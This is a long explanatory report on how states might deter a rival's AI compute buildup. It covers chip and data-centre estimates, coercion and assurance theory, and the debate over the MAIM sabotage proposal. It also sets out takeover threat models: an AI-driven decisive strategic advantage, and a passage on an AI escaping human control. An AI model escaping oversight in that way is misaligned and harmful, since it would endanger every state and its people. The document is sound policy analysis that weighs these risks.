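# Deterring a Rival's AI Compute Buildup with Public Commitments and Reversible Steps

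## What an AI compute buildup is and why a rival might try to restrain it

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centres. A compute buildup is a large, sustained expansion of a country's AI chips, its data centres and the power that feeds them. The United States and China are both undertaking one. Each worries about what the other could do with the added compute, and analysts have begun to ask how one state might persuade another to limit its buildup. Their proposals range from threats, such as sabotage or a cut in supplies, to offers to hold back if the rival does the same. Many rely on public commitments, monitoring, and steps that a government can take in stages and later undo.

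### From chips to working AI systems

An AI chip has two main parts. The logic die does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it store data and feed it to the die. The logic die sits idle while it waits for data, so a shortage of memory can hold back a chipmaker as much as a shortage of logic. Manufacturers mount the chips in servers and wire the servers together in racks. Nvidia, the American company behind most of the world's AI computing power, links 72 chips in one rack. Its Chinese competitor Huawei links 384 across 16 racks to compensate for its weaker chips, according to a September 2026 comparison of the two companies by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware.

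A data centre is the building or campus that houses, powers and cools the racks. To train a leading model, a developer uses tens of thousands of chips together to adjust the model's internal numbers, or weights, using a mass of data. The finished model is a file, and running it takes chips again for every user request. The number of copies a company can run at once depends on how many chips it has. The same data centre can train models, run them for users and support experiments.

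Two units describe the size of a compute buildup. The first is IT power, the electrical capacity of the computing hardware, in megawatts (MW). Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50%. The second is the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's rated processing power by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022, and multiplying the result by the number of chips. By its estimates for 2026, an average Huawei chip equals about 0.6 H100e and an average Nvidia chip almost 4. The unit compares only rated processing power and leaves out memory, networking and software. Epoch AI judges that Huawei's performance in use is probably lower than the unit suggests.

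### Why compute is easier to count and restrict than ideas or data

Chips are physical objects made in a handful of factories, and each can be used in only one place at a time. Training methods, by contrast, can travel in a paper or a researcher's head, and datasets and model weights can be copied across a border by cable, after which nobody can take them back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which argues for deterrence by threat of sabotage, compares chips with uranium, because states that secured uranium could enforce rules and negotiate treaties. A shortage of chips also limits what a thief can do with stolen ideas. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China's shortage might keep it from competing even if it had the same models as the United States.

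Large sites are also hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a campus in Inner Mongolia, uses satellite images to date land clearing to October 2023 and to show a first building in operation by June 2025. Analysts inferred that the building was running because the colours over its cooling towers were blurred, as happens when the fans are spinning. They estimate power from the cooling equipment, and compute from the power and chip type. The margins of error are wide, and according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

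Loose chips are much harder to track than buildings. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of all Chinese AI compute, and the upper bound more than half. The Federal Reserve (2026) similarly treats its own data on China as lower-bound estimates because the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. Compute is therefore easier to count than ideas or data, but still hard to count.

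### The two buildups in late 2026

Nearly all public figures on this subject are estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 was in the United States by October 2026, and about 10% was in China, including chips that China makes itself. An earlier count, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put the shares at 75% and 15%, but it covered a dataset of supercomputers, so the difference does not show that China's share has fallen.

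Estimates of the totals are rougher. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's stock at 17.1 million H100e, while Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply about 22 million at the end of 2025. If the shares above hold for those totals, the United States had roughly 12 to 16 million H100e and China about 2 million. These national figures combine sources with different dates, so they are reliable only to an order of magnitude.

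The largest American sites are much larger than the Chinese sites that Epoch AI has profiled. The American figures in the table come from Epoch AI's directory as of the end of November 2026. The Chinese figures come from the Horinger profile and Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, *Alibaba Zhangbei* and *AI data centers updates*.

| Site | Country | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) | Date of estimate |
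|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | US | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | late Nov 2026 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | US | 1,037 | 818,000 | late Nov 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | US | 824 | 1,019,000 | late Nov 2026 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | China | 221 | 123,000 | 30 Oct 2026 |
| Huawei Horinger | China | 170 | 81,000 | 6 Nov 2026 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | China | 169 | 32,000 | 14 Jul 2026 |
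| Envision Galaxy, Ulanqab | China | 118 | 48,000 | 1 Nov 2026 |

Comparing sites by megawatts overstates the computing capacity of the Chinese ones, whose chips do less work for the same electricity. Colossus 2 gets almost 1,200 H100e from each megawatt, while the VNET campus gets about 560 and Zhangbei about 190. A limit on power alone would therefore restrict the two countries' computing capacity very differently.

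More capacity is under construction. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 MW in 2028 and the VNET campus to reach 700 MW in the third quarter of 2027. By Epoch AI's count, the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* (October 2026). At these rates, any threshold that a government set in H100e today would soon be small relative to the compute being built.

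Morgan Stanley projected that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet would put $630 billion into data centres and other AI investment in 2026, according to Al Jazeera's *China's secret weapon in AI race with US*. Raymond's *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026*, a market-research page, attributes to China's state planning commission a plan for about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) between 2026 and 2030, or some $59 billion a year. The two sums are not directly comparable because the first covers four companies and the second covers a national computing network. The Chinese figure also comes from a secondary source.

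The gap in chip output is even wider. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's entire output for the year would not fill Colossus 2. However, Nvidia only designs its chips in the United States, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

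### What a rival fears

A government would hardly consider sabotage over commercial rivalry alone, but it might do so partly out of fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses the term for a position in which one state can get its way across every form of power and keep that ability indefinitely. In the usual account, AI systems do AI research, each improved system speeds up work on the next, and a small lead could quickly grow into a large one. The leader could then hinder its rivals' projects and turn its lead into economic and eventually military superiority. Chips matter at each step because automated researchers and workers both run on them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a nation's power may come to depend on how many AI chips it has.

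They also distinguish two degrees of superiority. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries even though their nuclear deterrents still worked, for instance by using a cyberweapon to destroy critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also neutralize those deterrents, perhaps by locating missile submarines.

The other fear is that a rival will lose control of its own system. An AI that escaped human control would endanger every state, including the one that built it, and Delaney observes that for China this would be no better than an American victory. A state that fears falling behind can try to catch up, but catching up would not prevent such an accident, and racing may make one more likely. A government that fears an accident therefore has a reason to want limits on both sides.

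There are strong reasons to doubt that anyone could achieve a decisive advantage, and nuclear weapons are the main one. The leader would have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory strike to a level it could accept, and Patell and Guest, drawing on other scholars, say this would require meeting a series of demanding technical conditions. Delaney argues that a state can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that even an exotic attack, such as tiny drones that jam missile launchers, would probably leave dozens of warheads usable. A laggard might also stay close enough behind, through copying or theft, to prevent a large lead from opening.

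It is still uncertain what governments will believe. Delaney thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds an AI that outperforms humans across all strategically important fields. That is one analyst's judgement, and he adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's methods will lead to such an AI. But a government that held this belief could act on it preventively even if it were wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before it matured.

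### A commercial data centre seen from abroad

A state that acts for its own security or prosperity can unintentionally make another feel less safe. The other may then respond in kind, leaving both worse off. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma.

On 6 August 2026, Envision, a Chinese green-technology company, announced the completion of the Galaxy Campus listed in the table. China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports that the campus can hold up to one million AI chips. w.media's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI infrastructure campus in Inner Mongolia* (2026) puts its design capacity at 2,000 MW and presents it as a business venture, the first flagship of a plan for green computing in deserts around the world.

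A Washington official whose job is to plan for the worst could see a Chinese compute buildup as a military threat. A million chips could serve shoppers and office workers or train a model for cyberwarfare, and the building would look the same from outside. If the United States follows the official's advice to tighten chip controls and build faster at home, Beijing sees a rival that is arming itself and trying to keep China weak, which gives it a reason to build more. This can happen even if neither government wanted dominance at the start.

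The size of a buildup is easy to misread. The announced capacity is one million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). If that refers to 8-bit arithmetic, a common standard for AI work, the full campus would equal about 500,000 H100s, a third of what Colossus 2 already has. About a tenth of the campus's announced capacity was running on 1 November.

Chinese military researchers have made the same inference about American companies. Research cited by Patell and Guest found that in their reactions to AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that mastered the board game Go, they consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They bought it mostly for commercial reasons, but the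 Chinese reading has some basis, since Google, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, has also accepted Pentagon awards with a ceiling of $200 million.

### Where a buildup can be slowed

The AI chip supply chain starts with chipmaking equipment. Dense chips require lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* lists only one supplier of the most advanced kind, the Dutch company ASML. American export controls restrict sales of advanced machines to China, and Epoch AI doubts that Chinese substitutes will arrive before 2030. Pressure on the equipment supply works slowly because it limits the factories that make future chips but doesn't affect chips already installed.

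A compute buildup also needs chips and memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) currently limits Huawei. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. China can bypass such limits by importing finished chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, calculates that exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

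A developer can also rent chips, and their owner may be in a third country. Most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI estimates that one campus in Johor, Malaysia, DayOne Nusajaya, has 473 MW, more than twice as much as the VNET campus. Rules that cover chip shipments but not remote access still allow developers to rent chips abroad.

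Finally, a campus needs land, cooling and either a grid connection or its own generators. Electricity is cheap in China, so power limits the buildup there less than chips do. Construction takes time everywhere. The first five buildings at the VNET campus each went from cleared ground to operation in roughly a year, and Epoch AI expects the next four to need about two. A rival watching the site therefore has a year or more of warning before a new building adds to total compute.

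These points do not give both governments equal leverage. The leading suppliers of equipment, chips and memory are in the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, and Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Washington and its partners can therefore apply pressure early in the supply chain. Delaney's list of actions China might take against an American project begins at the other end of the chain, with cyberattacks on training runs and data centres.

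## How threats and assurances work together

A government that wants a rival to limit its compute can try to cut off the rival's supplies or persuade it to hold back. Cutting off supplies, if it works, limits the rival whatever it decides. Persuasion by threat, which scholars call coercion, leaves the decision to the rival but changes what it can expect from each choice. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, traces the modern study of coercion to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Much of the field's vocabulary also comes from that book.

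### Deterrence, compellence, denial and punishment

Deterrence means persuading another party not to start something. Compellence means persuading it to stop or undo something it is already doing. In his chapter *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling argues that the two differ in timing and in who has to move first. A state that deters prepares its response, announces it and waits, indefinitely if possible. A state that compels usually has to start doing harm and continue until the other side gives way. In Schelling's comparison, a driver who parks across a road has nothing more to do, because a collision will happen only if someone else drives into the car. Another driver who wants the parked car to move has to drive at it so fast that only its owner can prevent the crash.

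Threats can also work through denial, which makes an action likely to fail, or punishment, which harms the rival even if the action succeeds. *Refining MAIM*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives arming an ally as an example of denial and imposing economic sanctions after an attack as an example of punishment. For a compute buildup, withholding chipmaking machines is mainly denial, and a tariff on unrelated goods is punishment. Some measures do both. For example, cutting chip supplies slows the buildup and also hurts companies that have no strategic purpose.

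The essay draws on the political scientist Michael Mazarr, who finds that credible denial tends to be more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate. However, denial may be too weak if it only delays the rival, and the deterring state may then have to add punishment. This is one of the essay's objections to MAIM, the plan by Hendrycks and colleagues to deter bids for AI dominance with threats of sabotage.

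### Why stopping a buildup is mostly compellence

The United States and China are already building up AI compute, so a demand that either one stop is mostly compellence. Schelling observes that a threat meant to end something already in progress, such as overflights or a blockade, is much like compellence even when the side making it calls it deterrence. Companies in both countries will keep installing chips by default, so the total will grow if a rival only waits.

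A compellent demand needs a deadline long enough for the rival to comply but short enough that it has to. If the computing power of newly sold chips keeps doubling every nine months, a rival given 18 months to comply would be adding compute at about four times today's rate by the deadline.

The demand must also state how much is enough. Schelling notes that "at all" is a clear answer for spy flights or for fishing inside a 12-mile limit, but much less clear for support to insurgents, which is complex and hard to observe or attribute. Compute has the same difficulty, and since no government would agree to have no data centres, a demand must name an amount. A halt could mean no new sites, no new chips at existing sites or no growth in total computing power, and a state could honour one while breaking the others.

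Pressure also hurts the state applying it for as long as the pressure lasts. Schelling recalls a film in which a pirate holds a knife to the throat of a captive who knows where money is hidden. Both men know that a dead captive cannot reveal where it is, so the threat fails. A government that bans chip sales faces a milder version of the problem, because its own companies lose revenue until the other side gives in.

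Part of a demand can still be deterrence. At Envision's Galaxy Campus, which is still mostly empty, a demand to remove the chips already running would be compellence, while a warning against filling the rest would be closer to deterrence. A buildup also takes years, and Schelling argues that when an action takes time, resistance after it has started may still change the mind of an opponent who did not believe the threat at first.

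States seldom succeed at coercion. In *The Art of Coercion* (2025), the political scientist Reid Pauly cites counts that put the success rate of American threats at 18, 29 and 31%, and another in which the stronger state achieved its compellent aims in 36% of cases. The rates depend on which cases scholars include, and they probably understate the influence of threats, since a target that gives way before anyone threatens it is not counted. But they give little support to the idea that superior power is enough to make coercion succeed.

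### The promise inside a threat

A man who hears "one more step and I shoot" has a reason to stop only if he thinks stopping will save him. Assurance is the promise not to impose the threatened penalty on a party that complies. Pauly distinguishes it from a reward and describes it as the conditional part of the stick. It differs from a general statement of goodwill because the coercer does intend harm if the other side refuses. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, writes that the victim has to know what the coercer wants and may need assurance about what the coercer does not want.

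Deterrence tends to supply its own assurance, because each day that the target holds back and goes unpunished makes the promise not to punish it easier to believe. With compellence, the target has no such record to rely on. A state told to move back a mile cannot know in advance whether it will then be told to move back another. The coercer may also have begun the punishment already, in which case it has to promise to stop.

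### A condition for holding back

A simple model shows how much the assurance matters. A government must choose between building up its compute and holding back. Building brings a benefit, B. A rival threatens a penalty of size C, and the government expects it with probability q if it builds. It also fears that the same penalty will fall with probability r even if it holds back. If holding back without a penalty is worth zero, then building is worth B − qC on average and holding back is worth −rC. Holding back is better when

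B < (q − r) × C.

All four quantities are the building government's own estimates. B is the difference between building and not building, so it includes any danger the government sees in falling behind. An offer of mutual restraint can lower B, because the government has less to fear from holding back if its rival does the same.

The numbers in the table are invented. The benefit is 10, the penalty is 40 and the probability of a penalty for building is 0.6. Only r changes from row to row.

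| r | Value of building | Value of holding back | (q − r) × C | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −14 | −4 | 20 | Hold back |
| 0.35 | −14 | −14 | 10 | Neither |
| 0.4 | −14 | −16 | 8 | Build |
| 0.6 | −14 | −24 | 0 | Build |

When r is 0.1, the right side of the condition is 20, which exceeds the benefit, so deterrence holds. When r is 0.4, the right side is 8 and deterrence fails, even though the threat is as severe and as likely as before.

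A heavier penalty can make up for a poor assurance, up to a point. Any penalty above 20 is enough when r is 0.1, but the penalty has to exceed 50 when r is 0.4. If r equals q, no penalty is large enough, because the government would suffer just as much if it obeyed.

A coercer can also raise both probabilities at once. Preparations for an attack or a new sanctions law might raise q from 0.6 to 0.9. If they also persuade the government that the penalty is coming anyway, r might rise from 0.4 to 0.7, and the right side would still be 8. The coercer would have spent effort making its threat more credible and gained nothing. Pauly calls this trade-off the assurance dilemma. Schelling points out that the outcome can be even worse with surprise attack, because an enemy who expects to be hit regardless has more reason to strike first.

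Denial lowers the other side of the condition, the expected benefit of building. If the prospect of interference cut that benefit from 10 to 5, the government would do better to hold back even with r at 0.4.

### Why targets expect punishment anyway

Iraq in the 1990s came close to the case where q equals r. After the Gulf War it destroyed its weapons of mass destruction programme and admitted inspectors, though it never disclosed everything. Pauly concludes from captured Iraqi records that the leadership came to believe no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and he chose to defy the inspectors.

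A target can fear that complying will not bring relief, even when the coercer means what it promises. One penalty may be tied to several demands. In the 1980s, South Africa's government saw no relief to be gained by giving up its nuclear weapons, because it expected sanctions over apartheid to continue. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues until Congress passed broad anti-apartheid sanctions, which shows that the party making the promise may not control the penalty. Compliance can also reveal something the coercer did not know and so lead to new demands.

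The same fears could arise over compute. Washington might ask China to limit its data centres while keeping chip controls in place because of Taiwan. Another supplier country might keep its own restrictions. A government that declared all its data centres to satisfy a rival would also give that rival's armed forces a list of targets.

Libya shows how a coercer can reduce such fears. In the talks that led Libya to renounce nuclear weapons in 2003, American and British negotiators kept out parties that might have wrecked the bargain. They also privately shared intelligence from inside the black-market network that had supplied Libya, so Muammar Qaddafi knew they would learn little from a confession. Eight years later, American and British air power helped to topple him, which gave later targets a reason for doubt, although Iran still accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015.

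Iran scaled back its work on nuclear weapons in 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, although nobody had tried to reassure it. This counts against a strong version of Pauly's argument. Pauly replies that Iran made only a partial concession and moved the programme to activities that were easier to deny. Both readings fit the simple condition, in which a very large C can make up for a small gap between q and r, so assurance is best understood as a matter of degree.

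Power can also weaken an assurance. A stronger state is more likely to win a fight, so its threats are easier to believe, but it can also more easily make further demands later. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested this idea in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary 2025 crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. The researchers varied which country had military superiority in the region and whether China had kept to an earlier settlement with Vietnam.

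Greater Chinese power made China's threats more credible and its assurances less credible. A record of keeping to the settlement with Vietnam made the assurances more credible. Respondents were more willing to accept the demand when they believed both the threat and the assurance. They were ordinary citizens judging a dispute over islands, and a cabinet deciding the future of its AI industry might weigh threats and assurances differently. Still, the result suggests that Washington's hold over the chip supply, which makes its threats more credible, may make its promises of restraint less credible. Monteiro writes elsewhere that the United States has to persuade its foes that it will punish them "if and only if" they defy it.

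### Why a rising state cannot easily promise restraint

A shift in power can make an assurance hard to believe even between states that understand each other perfectly. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) notes that war destroys things both sides value, so some peaceful division should leave both better off than fighting. He shows that war can still occur when both sides are fully informed, whereas many accounts of war depend on each side being unsure of the other's strength or resolve.

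His argument concerns a state that expects to grow stronger and a rival that expects to decline. The rising state would like to promise that it will not use its future strength to demand more, but no higher authority can enforce the promise, and the rising state will have a reason to break it once it is stronger. The declining state may therefore attack while its chances are still good. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* stresses that both states would prefer the promise to a war and that both know it would be worthless.

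Another invented example shows how large the shift has to be. Two states divide a yearly income. A war would permanently destroy 20% of it, and the winner would take all the rest from then on. The rising state has a 30% chance of winning today. If the declining state attacks now, it has a 70% chance of taking the remaining 80%, so it can expect 56% of the original income each year.

If the declining state waits, the outcome depends on how much stronger the rising state becomes. If the rising state's chance of winning a war grows to 50%, it could insist on the 40% it would expect from fighting. The declining state would keep 60%, so waiting would be better than attacking now. If the chance grows to 60%, the rising state could insist on 48%. The declining state would then keep only 52% and would do better to attack at once.

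In Powell's model, the declining state fights when D × (1 − d) is greater than d, where D is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the share of the income that war destroys. This holds if both states value the future almost as highly as the present. If war destroys 20% of the income, any increase of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. Slower shifts are less dangerous because the rising state can compensate its rival along the way.

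Powell also describes how war can start without such a shift. A state may decide that one attempt to eliminate a threat would cost less than indefinitely maintaining the forces to deter it. A government facing an open-ended race in AI spending might reason the same way.

Patell and Guest apply Powell's argument to AI, where a lead might bring a very large shift in power. They think reassuring a rival may be easier in practice than in the model. A government that doubts whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, or whether the United States would use one to threaten its survival, needs less reassurance than one that is certain of both.

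If a state complies with a demand to stop building and its rival continues, it becomes weaker each year and less able to resist the next demand, so its estimate of r should rise. Pauly gives the example of Czechoslovakia, which lost its border fortifications when it ceded the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938. A limit on one country's compute would weaken it in a similar way, but a limit on both countries could leave the balance of power roughly unchanged.

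In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises his research with Alexandre Debs, in which they argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment and few from economic growth. If rivals can clearly see a state's investment, the prospect of a preventive war deters the state from making it and peace holds, so war requires uncertainty about whether the state has decided to invest.

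A compute buildup fits neither category neatly, because it is a deliberate but mostly commercial investment. Deterrence should work better against a large, visible campus than against hidden chips or a hidden purpose.

The theory is also hard to test. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that the theory concerns what leaders expect, while the usual data record only the power states already have.

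### What the simple condition omits

The condition has no separate term for the coercer's intentions, because only the target's beliefs about them affect its choice. Those beliefs may be badly wrong. Cebul and colleagues cite the political scientist Thomas Christensen on the Korean War. When American forces crossed the 38th parallel in October 1950, Mao concluded that war with the United States was inevitable. His estimate of r was therefore high regardless of Washington's intentions, and he dismissed later American promises of restraint.

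Beliefs about the benefit may be just as important. The gap between q and r cannot exceed 1, so a threat fails if the target values building more than it fears the penalty. MIRI's essay says that leaders who see a choice between lasting dominance and subjugation may accept very large risks. It adds that uncertainty could make them cautious or encourage them to assume the worst. The condition uses averages and does not represent either reaction.

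It also omits rewards. With r at 0.4 in the earlier example, a reward worth 3 would make holding back the better choice, since 8 plus 3 is more than 10. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* argue that in practice promises of reward are better suited to compellence and threats to deterrence. When a promise succeeds, however, the state that made it has to provide the reward.

Domestic politics on both sides complicates the bargain. The United States joined the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and later withdrew, so a government offered an American assurance must estimate what the next administration will do. Powell describes a related problem within a country, where factions that cannot trust one another to share the gains of peace may cause a war that a united government would have avoided.

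Finally, in the model a government decides whether to build, but private companies make most of the investments in AI compute. A company may collect most of the benefit and bear little of the penalty. If it gained the full 10 but expected to bear only a quarter of the penalty of 40, then with r at 0.1 the right side of its condition would be 5, and it would build. Its government, facing the whole penalty, would prefer it to stop. A threat against the state would then work only if the state could and would restrain its companies. MIRI's essay suggests that a government might let them continue because it fears that any interference would make it lose the race.

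## Threats to disable a rival's AI projects

In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a plan called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that tries to build superintelligence first and alone can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The plan's name comes from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which a state that attacks first can expect a devastating counterattack.

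### The claim that MAIM is already the default

Hendrycks and colleagues offer MAIM both as advice and as a description of the current situation. A state that fears a rival's AI, or an accident with it, has a reason to act early, and it has the means because the largest data centres stand in the open. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual and could push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still sabotage it. Any government planning a bid for dominance must therefore assume that some rival will stop it. On this account, states need a shared understanding of their situation but not a treaty.

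If MAIM were already the default, one might expect states to threaten or sabotage each other's AI projects. *Refining MAIM*, MIRI's April 2025 essay, asks why nobody had yet observed this, apart from export controls. A defender of the claim that MAIM is already the default could answer that no project had come close enough to superintelligence, or that successful covert sabotage stays hidden. Either may be true, but the claim would then be a forecast of what governments will do later.

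### The escalation ladder and its upkeep

The plan arranges possible attacks on an escalation ladder. It starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. At the top are broader hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. They want each side to know the order of these steps and the other's readiness to escalate, so that neither mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war.

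They do not expect the standoff to maintain itself. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their own missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Similarly, governments would agree not to fortify their AI data centres. Governments would also say which projects they consider destabilising and keep smuggled chips away from reckless regimes. New data centres would go in remote places, so that an attack would not endanger a city.

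Transparency is the hardest part of maintaining the standoff. Unless a rival can distinguish a project to build superintelligence from a data centre that runs AI services for customers, it may attack both. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, including some by AI systems that would examine a site's code and report only whether the site complied, an idea they call speculative. They intend the standoff to be temporary, since states that want the benefits of more capable AI would have a reason to accept verification.

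Some of these measures involve a trade-off. If AI facilities are built in remote areas, an attack would kill fewer people, which makes the threat easier to believe but also makes an attack more tempting.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

MIRI's essay, published as its author's own view, draws seven conditions from the general literature on deterrence and applies them to MAIM. The table summarises the results.

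| Condition | Verdict on MAIM | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | Not met | AI improves in broad, general ways, and the last step to dominance may be very short |
| The deterrer can monitor the red line | Not met | Even developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will do |
| The deterrer can communicate the red line clearly | Not met | Progress is gradual, with no single event to point to |
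| The deterrer's capability is credible | Doubtful | Sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it |
| The deterrer's will is credible | Doubtful | Open attacks risk escalation, though climbing a ladder could show resolve |
| The threat outweighs what the rival could gain | Probably not met | A delay is a small price for a chance at lasting dominance |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Uncertain | Leaders may fear losses, but fear of a rival may push them to gamble |

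The essay treats the first three conditions together and calls the lack of usable red lines the main problem. It also has doubts about capability, partly because even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. AI developers also watch training closely, so they might notice interference and return to an earlier copy of the model. In two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both continued more slowly. The essay acknowledges that this is a small sample.

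The essay's sharpest objection is that the plan is circular. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the threat of attack gives a state the leverage to demand inspections. But the threat has to be tied to a red line, and without inspections the state may be unable to tell whether its rival has crossed that line. It would then need inspections before it could make the threat meant to secure them. The state could instead threaten other industries until the rival opens its data centres. According to the essay, this appears to be unprecedented, states would probably resist it as blackmail, and any transparency gained this way would need close scrutiny.

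*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) is the main published defence of the plan. In their account, deterrence starts with what each state can do alone, including spying, and grows into a system of inspection. This works only if spies can tell automated AI research from ordinary software work. A red line that states could check by satellite would avoid much of this difficulty, which is one argument for basing it on compute.

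### Objections and replies

Other critics question the comparison with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* lists seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear attack is unmistakable. The victim can see it coming, knows who launched it, keeps enough weapons to retaliate and can be nearly certain that the retaliation will get through. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. A bid for superintelligence, by contrast, has no clear starting point and may go undetected. Governments may not know who sabotaged what, or whether sabotage would work.

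Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem is that a state can deter sabotage of its AI projects. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Washington could encourage that preference by promising massive retaliation, fortifying its data centres and hiding its research progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this course risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without strong coordination on red lines.

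Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM should not be judged by the requirements of MAD. Under MAIM, a state threatens to act before a rival's project succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack, so it needs neither a surviving arsenal nor proof of who was responsible. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have never said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

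The reply is only partly convincing. A developer that expects anonymous sabotage has less to gain from building. But a threat also depends on assuring the target that a concession will stop the attacks, and a government that does not know who is sabotaging its projects cannot know what to concede. The power-grid example also supports the critics. If an ambiguous nuclear threat deters attacks on the grid, it might deter attacks on AI data centres too. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage would be self-defence against a bid for total power, but they do not explain why the target would see it that way.

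Delaney later estimated the probability of the whole sequence at about 25%. This is the product of three guesses: a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, a 60% chance that China then takes action that delays American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that Washington then backs down. The result is sensitive to each guess. If the second and third probabilities were 80%, it would be 45%.

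Delaney doubts the second step because attacks on another country's civilian AI sites are far outside accepted conduct. China might also fear escalation, or expect to stay close behind by copying. At the third step, the United States might think China was bluffing, since Beijing has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. The United States might also continue its AI work in fortified sites.

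Hendrycks and Khoja had already answered similar doubts in the joint article. They wrote that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to spy on a rival's technology and prepare to disrupt it. They also argued that norms adapt to new dangers, since MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Delaney accepts that norms can change quickly but still thinks it may be psychologically and institutionally difficult to begin. The agencies' readiness does not show that beginning would be easy, because they prepare attacks routinely but a country's leaders must decide to order one.

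Another critique concerns what each side can see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) appeared on a website that Hendrycks himself edits. It describes four difficulties:

- Chips and data centres are imperfect signs of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model, R1, that it had built with far less computing infrastructure than its American competitors used.
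- A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it.
- Many laboratories at many sites would need watching.
- Spying on a rival's progress looks much like stealing its methods, so the watching itself could raise tensions.

Because of these difficulties, Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and think it was racing to superintelligence, or might miss a new type of model that mattered more than any number of chips. Each side also knows that the other could mistake a harmless project for a threat, which gives both a reason to strike early.

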